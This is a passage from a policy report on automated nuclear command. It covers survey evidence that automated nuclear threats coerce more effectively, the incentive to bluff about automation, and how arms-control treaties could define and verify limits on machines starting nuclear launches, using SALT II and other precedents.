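| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

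These figures are in percentage points. For the public, the 12.3 points are the difference between average estimates of the chance of nuclear use, not between the shares of people who expected it. In their War on the Rocks article about the research, Schwartz and Horowitz report this result as "over 13 percentage points". That figure may come from the 2024 survey, which fits the article's description of over 1,000 participants, but the paper's main text gives a figure above 13 only for accidents.

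The headline figure of nine points makes the result for MPs look more certain than it is. Among 117 people, it is a net change of about ten MPs. The paper gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. If the test was two-sided, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 1 to 17 points. The MPs were also asked only whether Britain should join in using missiles or strike aircraft, so someone who opposed that could still have supported helping Estonia in other ways.

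Oddly, automation made MPs more cautious without making them think nuclear use more likely. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, because nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The threat's wording affected the MPs' estimates more than automation did. They gave a vaguer threat, which did not mention nuclear weapons, a 34.3 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use.

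The experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "automated". People may also have reacted to other details in the automated version, which mentioned AI, a system that was already on and, in 2023, a computer that replaced Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz define automated nuclear use as a system that, once turned on, could launch without further human intervention, and cite the Pentagon directive that uses nearly the same words for an *autonomous* weapon. To measure the effect of the label, researchers would have to describe the same machine to everyone and vary only whether they called it automated, autonomous or AI.

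Even so, the results suggest that people respond to the loss of human control. When the researchers removed the sentence saying a computer would decide, the public still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. A crewed Perimeter would not match either wording, since an officer could still refuse to launch.

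### Bluffing about automation

A state could try to gain these advantages by bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automation makes threats more effective, leaders have a reason to claim they have automated their forces when they have not. A bluff would avoid the risk that a malfunction might start a war. Other governments could not easily expose the bluff, because no state would share the source code of a real system and let an enemy look for weaknesses.

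Their survey avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to judge for itself. It might doubt the claim because leaders rarely like to give up personal control, but it might be more inclined to believe a leader who was losing a war or did not trust the military. Recent progress in AI also makes such a system easier to imagine. A leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the same threat again.

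The target does not have to be certain for a bluff to work. Let q be the probability that the system is real, a the chance of nuclear use if it is real, and h the chance if a person still decides. The overall chance of nuclear use is then

q × a + (1 − q) × h

Suppose a is 90 per cent and h is 40 per cent, close to the MPs' estimate for a human-controlled threat. If the target thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the system exists, its estimate still rises from 40 to 50 per cent, so a claim can make the threat more frightening even when the target thinks the claim is probably false.

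The vagueness of "automated" would also let a leader mislead without lying. Suppose that during a crisis Russia switched on Perimeter, with a crew in the bunker, and announced that it had activated its automated retaliation system. The statement would be true, because the sensors and the transfer of authority are automated. A government that thought this meant no person could stop the launch might back down, or might attack the system before it could be used. The Russian leader could later say truthfully that a human had been in control all along.

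## What verification and treaty drafting require of a definition

Rivals who sign an arms agreement need terms that each can check against the other's conduct. During the Cold War, neither superpower could inspect the other's silos and aircraft at will, so negotiators defined weapons largely by features that satellites could see. Software has far fewer features that an outside observer can detect.

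Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explain in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that checking matters because a state that secretly breaks an agreement may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps it. The checks an agreement needs depend partly on how important the weapons are and how hard it is to tell prohibited systems from permitted ones. Drafters can influence only the second of these factors, by choosing a definition that makes prohibited systems easier to recognise.

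### How negotiators counted missiles and bombers

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), usually called SALT II, limited each country to 2,400 long-range nuclear delivery systems, such as missile launchers and heavy bombers. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

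SALT II also had a separate limit on missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. A satellite cannot count the warheads inside a closed silo, so the negotiators counted by type. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead. The treaty applied the same principle to launchers.

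Suppose a country had 200 silos of one type, with multiple-warhead missiles in 120 and single-warhead missiles in 80. All 200 would count towards the limit. That is 80 too many, but the other country could check the figure by watching missile tests and counting silos. To keep new silos for single-warhead missiles from counting, the owner would have to make them look different from outside.

The negotiators of New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, also gave up some accuracy to make counting easier. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles.

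Aircraft posed a further problem because planes of the same type can do different jobs. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that refuelled other planes in flight, as well as Myasishchev bombers. Under SALT II, every plane of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features indicating that the plane could not do a heavy bomber's job, and the other country had to be able to verify them with its own satellites and other remote sensors.

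A change to one of the tankers would meet the standard only if it were both visible to satellites and related to the plane's function. Satellites could see the word "TANKER" painted on the wings, but the plane could still drop bombs. Removing the bomb-aiming equipment would stop the plane from bombing accurately, but satellites would see no change. Replacing the bomb bay with a fixed fuel tank that altered the shape of the fuselage would meet both requirements.

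The negotiators sometimes accepted a weaker distinction. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from one with them. The US Air Force added curved fairings to the wing roots of its cruise-missile B-52Gs so that Soviet satellites could recognise the aircraft. The fairings served only to identify them, since a B-52 could carry the missiles without fairings. For the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber, the two governments simply agreed that it was a different type and that this set no precedent.

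Cruise missiles are the closest precedent for the problem that software now poses. Under SALT II, a single test flight of more than 600 km put every missile of that type in a longer-range class. But as Robert O'Neill pointed out when introducing Huisken's study of the weapon, outsiders cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type by inspecting it or monitoring its test flights. A missile tested to 590 km with a half-full tank might fly twice as far in a war.

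*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a verification problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked similar from outside but had a different warhead arrangement. Experts developed a detector that let inspectors tell the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions.

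### Why software is harder to check

Boulanin and colleagues write that AI "does not lend itself well to verification", unlike warheads and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. One reason is that code is hidden. An air-defence system's radars and launchers look the same whether it runs on hand-written rules or a trained model, so another state cannot tell which it uses unless the owner reveals it.

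People can also copy code in seconds. A country that deletes a program may still have a copy on a memory stick, whereas it would need a factory and months of work to replace a destroyed missile.

Changes to software may leave no visible trace. For example, the program at a launch center might have a setting that requires an officer to confirm each order. Inspectors could read the code on Monday and find the setting switched on, and an engineer could switch it off on Tuesday without changing how the building, the missiles or the antennas look.

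Inspectors could make such changes easier to detect by recording a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program would almost certainly change the hash. For a sound 256-bit hash, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10^77. But a match only shows that the file is the one the inspectors saw. The launch computers could still be running a different file, or a second computer could be connected to the same missiles.

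Large neural networks are also opaque, so inspectors who had all of a network's parameters might still disagree about what it would do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from the scarcity of bomb material. A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can specify how much matters, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Some researchers hope computing power could serve the same purpose for AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda argues that the comparison has serious limits, because a model's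 abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods.

Fujimoto and Benz still think limits on computing power might work for military AI, where they suspect computing power is more closely related to risk, and they call for research to find out. Such limits may eventually help with large models. They would not stop the simplest danger in nuclear command, a program that fires missiles whenever an alarm sounds, because such a program needs almost no computing power.

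### Four ways to define what a treaty limits

Drafters could define what a treaty prohibits by technique, by function, by the human role or by conduct. Whichever they choose, they need to ask whether an outsider can observe it, whether the wording will last as technology changes, whether it is clear what is prohibited and what is allowed, and whether a state can escape the rule by relabelling its equipment.

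A rule based on **technique** might ban machine learning from nuclear command. Outsiders could not observe compliance, just as they cannot tell what runs an air-defence system. The line between banned and permitted systems is fairly clear, apart from cases such as a hand-written alarm whose threshold engineers fitted to data. But a laboratory could get round the ban by converting a trained model into a list of if–then rules and installing the list, which would repeat the model's mistakes. The designers of the cruise missile in the earlier example could make a similar change by replacing its planning program with stored routes.

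A rule based on function might prohibit machines from selecting nuclear targets or starting a nuclear launch. Such a rule would remain applicable as technology changes, because it covers a relay circuit from 1985 as much as a language model. The meaning of "starting" a launch is fairly clear, but "selecting" targets is less so, since software that reduces 50 options to three has done much of the selecting.

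A state might relabel a launch program as a "communications relay" that merely forwards an order. Drafters could prevent this by describing the effect: no launch order may reach the forces unless a person has issued it. They would also have to address gradual changes in how a tool is used. The Federation of American Scientists recommends firm barriers to keep tools introduced for support tasks from being used in more sensitive decisions without new tests and a new authorisation.

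Satellites could not show whether a state was complying with a rule about function, but inspectors on the ground might be able to check part of it without reading any code. Boulanin and colleagues recommend keeping early-warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. An inspector could look for a cable connecting the two. This separation is the closest equivalent in nuclear command to the tanker's fuel tank, because it is observable and also prevents the prohibited function. It is weaker evidence, however, because a hidden cable or radio link could connect the systems.

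A rule based on the **human role** might require a person to order every launch. Supporters of limits on conventional autonomous weapons often favour this approach. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that legal precedent supports a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. Political scientist Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* also discusses a binding duty to keep such control, and considers regulation difficult but feasible.

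Such a duty avoids the need to decide which machines are autonomous. But, as with the national pledges, a state could meet it with an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends, or with a standing order that a leader signed in peacetime. A drafter can at least rule out the standing order by requiring an authorised person to give the order after the warning arrives and by stating that silence never counts as consent.

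A rule based on **conduct** restricts where and how states operate their machines. For example, it might keep uncrewed vessels at least 50 km from bases for nuclear-armed submarines. A vessel moving at 10 km/h would take five hours to cross that zone, which would give governments time to call each other. Drafters should write "uncrewed" instead of "autonomous", because an observer may be able to see that a vessel has no crew but cannot see whether someone is steering it by radio. A state could evade the rule by putting one sailor aboard or denying that the vessel was its own.

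| Basis of the rule | Can an outsider observe it? | Will it last? | Is the line clear? | Can relabelling evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: no machine learning | No | Only until engineers adopt other methods | Mostly | Yes, by converting a model into written rules |
| Function: no machine starts a launch or selects targets | Partly, with inspectors on site | Yes | Yes for launch, less so for targets | With difficulty, if the rule describes the effect |
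| Human role: a person must give the order | Partly, through records and exercises | Yes | Only if the rule specifies the act and its timing | Yes, through standing orders or automatic approval |
| Conduct: no uncrewed vessels near certain bases | Often, though less well under water | Yes | Yes, if the rule gives a distance | Partly |

The conduct rule is the easiest to check but would not cover the launch program. To prohibit that program, drafters would have to combine a test of function with a test of the human role and accept weaker checks. Adding a test of technique would help little, because it is the hardest of the four to observe and the easiest to evade.

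### Records, declarations and reviews

Gubrud and Altmann were among the first to propose ways of proving that a person had controlled an attack. Their central proposal is that armed forces keep secure records of their operators' decisions. Their work concerns conventional weapons such as armed drones, which about 40 countries now possess (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

The control station could create such a record whenever an operator approves an attack, saving what the screen showed, what the operator did and when. It then sends only a hash of the record to an international body, which learns nothing about the attack from it. If another country later claims that the weapon chose its own target, the owner hands over the full record and investigators recalculate the hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the hash was sent. If each record also contains the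 hash of the one before it, nobody can remove one from the middle undetected.

An army could still cheat by recording a false approval at the time of the attack, which is one reason to combine records with other checks. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann suggest routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, store and use remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons, alongside each state's own intelligence. They think the prospect of proof should be enough to deter states from using a banned weapon.

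That reasoning does not apply to nuclear war, since the prospect of an audit afterwards would deter few governments from automating retaliation. Records could be more useful in peacetime, when every false alarm and exercise would produce evidence of who assessed the warning, what they consulted and how long they took. If an officer had approved 200 recommendations in an average of two seconds each, reviewers would have good reason to doubt that anyone was checking them.

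States could also declare their procedures. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that they explain how they keep human control over AI in early-warning systems, and guarantee that they have not fully automated launch decisions. Other governments could not simply trust these declarations, because a state might hide its automation or bluff about it. But a specific declaration is easier to disprove than a vague promise of "human control", which almost no evidence could contradict. If a government says that two officers must confirm every warning, evidence from a defector or an intercepted exercise could show that this is false.

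Fail-safe reviews are a more private method, in which independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022, and Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), wants them in every nuclear-armed country. It warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

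A fail-safe review avoids much of the argument about definitions because reviewers can examine anything that might contribute to a mistaken launch, whether a language model, a written rule or a 46-cent chip. They can also test the officers and the software together, as participants in a 2026 Federation of American Scientists meeting advised. A review makes a country's own system safer, but rivals see little or nothing of the results, so it does not verify that the country is keeping a promise.

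### Rules for encounters

Su and colleagues suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of equipment. One of their models is the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and required ships to signal their intentions when manoeuvring near one another. It did not limit the number or type of ships. Su and colleagues also mention a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities and a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters in the Western Pacific, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

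This approach suits uncrewed vehicles, because a captain can see what a nearby vessel is doing without knowing what software it uses. It suits data analysis much less well, because a submarine's crew cannot see an algorithm analysing recordings of its engine. Su and colleagues include a December 2023 test among the activities that might need new procedures. In that test, Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to process sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines.

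Bilateral agreements may also leave out the country that causes a crisis. A participant at a workshop for SIPRI's 2020 study imagined Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detecting an unknown underwater object. Russia puts its forces on alert, and the United States notices and does the same. The object is a drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and not told Washington. A Russian-American agreement on minimum distances would not have kept this drone away. A duty to report lost drones might have prevented the crisis, but only if the ally had accepted it too.

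### The secrecy objection

Governments have good reason to keep outsiders away from nuclear command systems, because someone who read the code that authenticates launch orders might learn how to block or forge one. Boulanin and colleagues think a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to give outsiders such access, and that a ban on fully automated nuclear command might therefore lack a verification system, as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does.

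The Biological Weapons Convention is not a reassuring precedent, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why its members have never agreed on formal verification: the range of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Nuclear command systems would be easier in one respect, since only nine states have them and private companies do not run their own.

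One reply to the secrecy objection is that inspectors do not need to see everything. With the neutron detector, they could answer a narrow question about a missile without studying its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz propose that rivals agree on which parts of an AI system to open to inspection, such as its code, parameters, training data or logs, and use methods that protect the rest.

Inspectors might, for instance, feed a simulated attack into a command system and see whether it issued a launch order with no one touching the controls. They would learn whether the system had issued the order by itself, but not how it authenticated orders. The owner could defeat the test by switching off an automatic mode beforehand, so the result would be weak evidence on its own. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that there is not yet a computing system that all rivals would trust to make sensitive measurements.

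Another reply is that states may have little reason to cheat. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might want its enemies to keep people in charge of their weapons, because fully autonomous systems would be more dangerous to everyone. A secret automatic retaliation system also has little value as a deterrent, since an enemy cannot fear a system it does not know about. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter and kept it secret. Self-interest may make violations less likely, but a government that feared a surprise attack could still decide that guaranteed retaliation justified breaking its promise.

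### Whether definitions must come first

According to Su and colleagues, Russia has argued that any discussion of frameworks for governing AI is premature because states lack a common understanding. Participants in SIPRI's workshops also generally considered a new arms control agreement premature in 2020, partly because the debate was so new. Boulanin and colleagues call a common vocabulary a prerequisite for cooperative measures to reduce risk, but they still urge states to explore such an agreement.

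The history of the word "heavy" supports this caution. In a 1972 interim agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the Soviet Union would not accept a definition of a heavy missile. The United States announced its own, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets then replaced many of their light missiles with the much larger SS-19. When the two governments later defined the term in SALT II, they agreed that a heavy missile was one heavier than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile either had deployed by then.

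The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that crucial terms in the talks were left undefined because of Soviet interests in weapons that were under development or about to be tested. The foundation is a conservative American research institute, and its study is critical of the talks.

If that is right, it is also a reason to distrust calls for delay. A government that is developing a weapon benefits from a treaty with vague terms, but even more from having no treaty while diplomats debate the terms. The 1972 agreement at least froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which both countries could count without agreeing on the meaning of "heavy".

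Other treaties have worked without complete definitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, does not define "nuclear weapon". This precedent is only partly useful, because governments disagree far more often about what counts as AI than about what counts as a nuclear bomb.

SALT II offers a better model. It listed the existing heavy bombers, added a general clause for future planes that could do the same job at least as well, and left the criteria for judging those planes to a standing US–Soviet commission. A nuclear AI agreement could similarly list a few prohibited arrangements, such as a direct link from an alarm to a launch order, and set up a commission to consider new ones.

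Recent proposals mostly favour starting with what states can already agree on. The Federation of American Scientists recommends building norms gradually, including through talks about terminology, instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution. Fujimoto and Benz doubt the time is right for full AI arms control, but want discussions of definitions and verification to begin now. They hope these discussions will discourage states from building weapons that nobody could verify later.

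How much states must agree on definitions beforehand depends on the rule. A ban on "AI in nuclear command" would need a definition of AI, while a ban on machines starting a nuclear launch would only need agreement on what counts as starting a launch and as a person's order. Rules of conduct may need even less precision. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed that ships watching each other should stay far enough apart to avoid the risk of collision, without specifying a distance.
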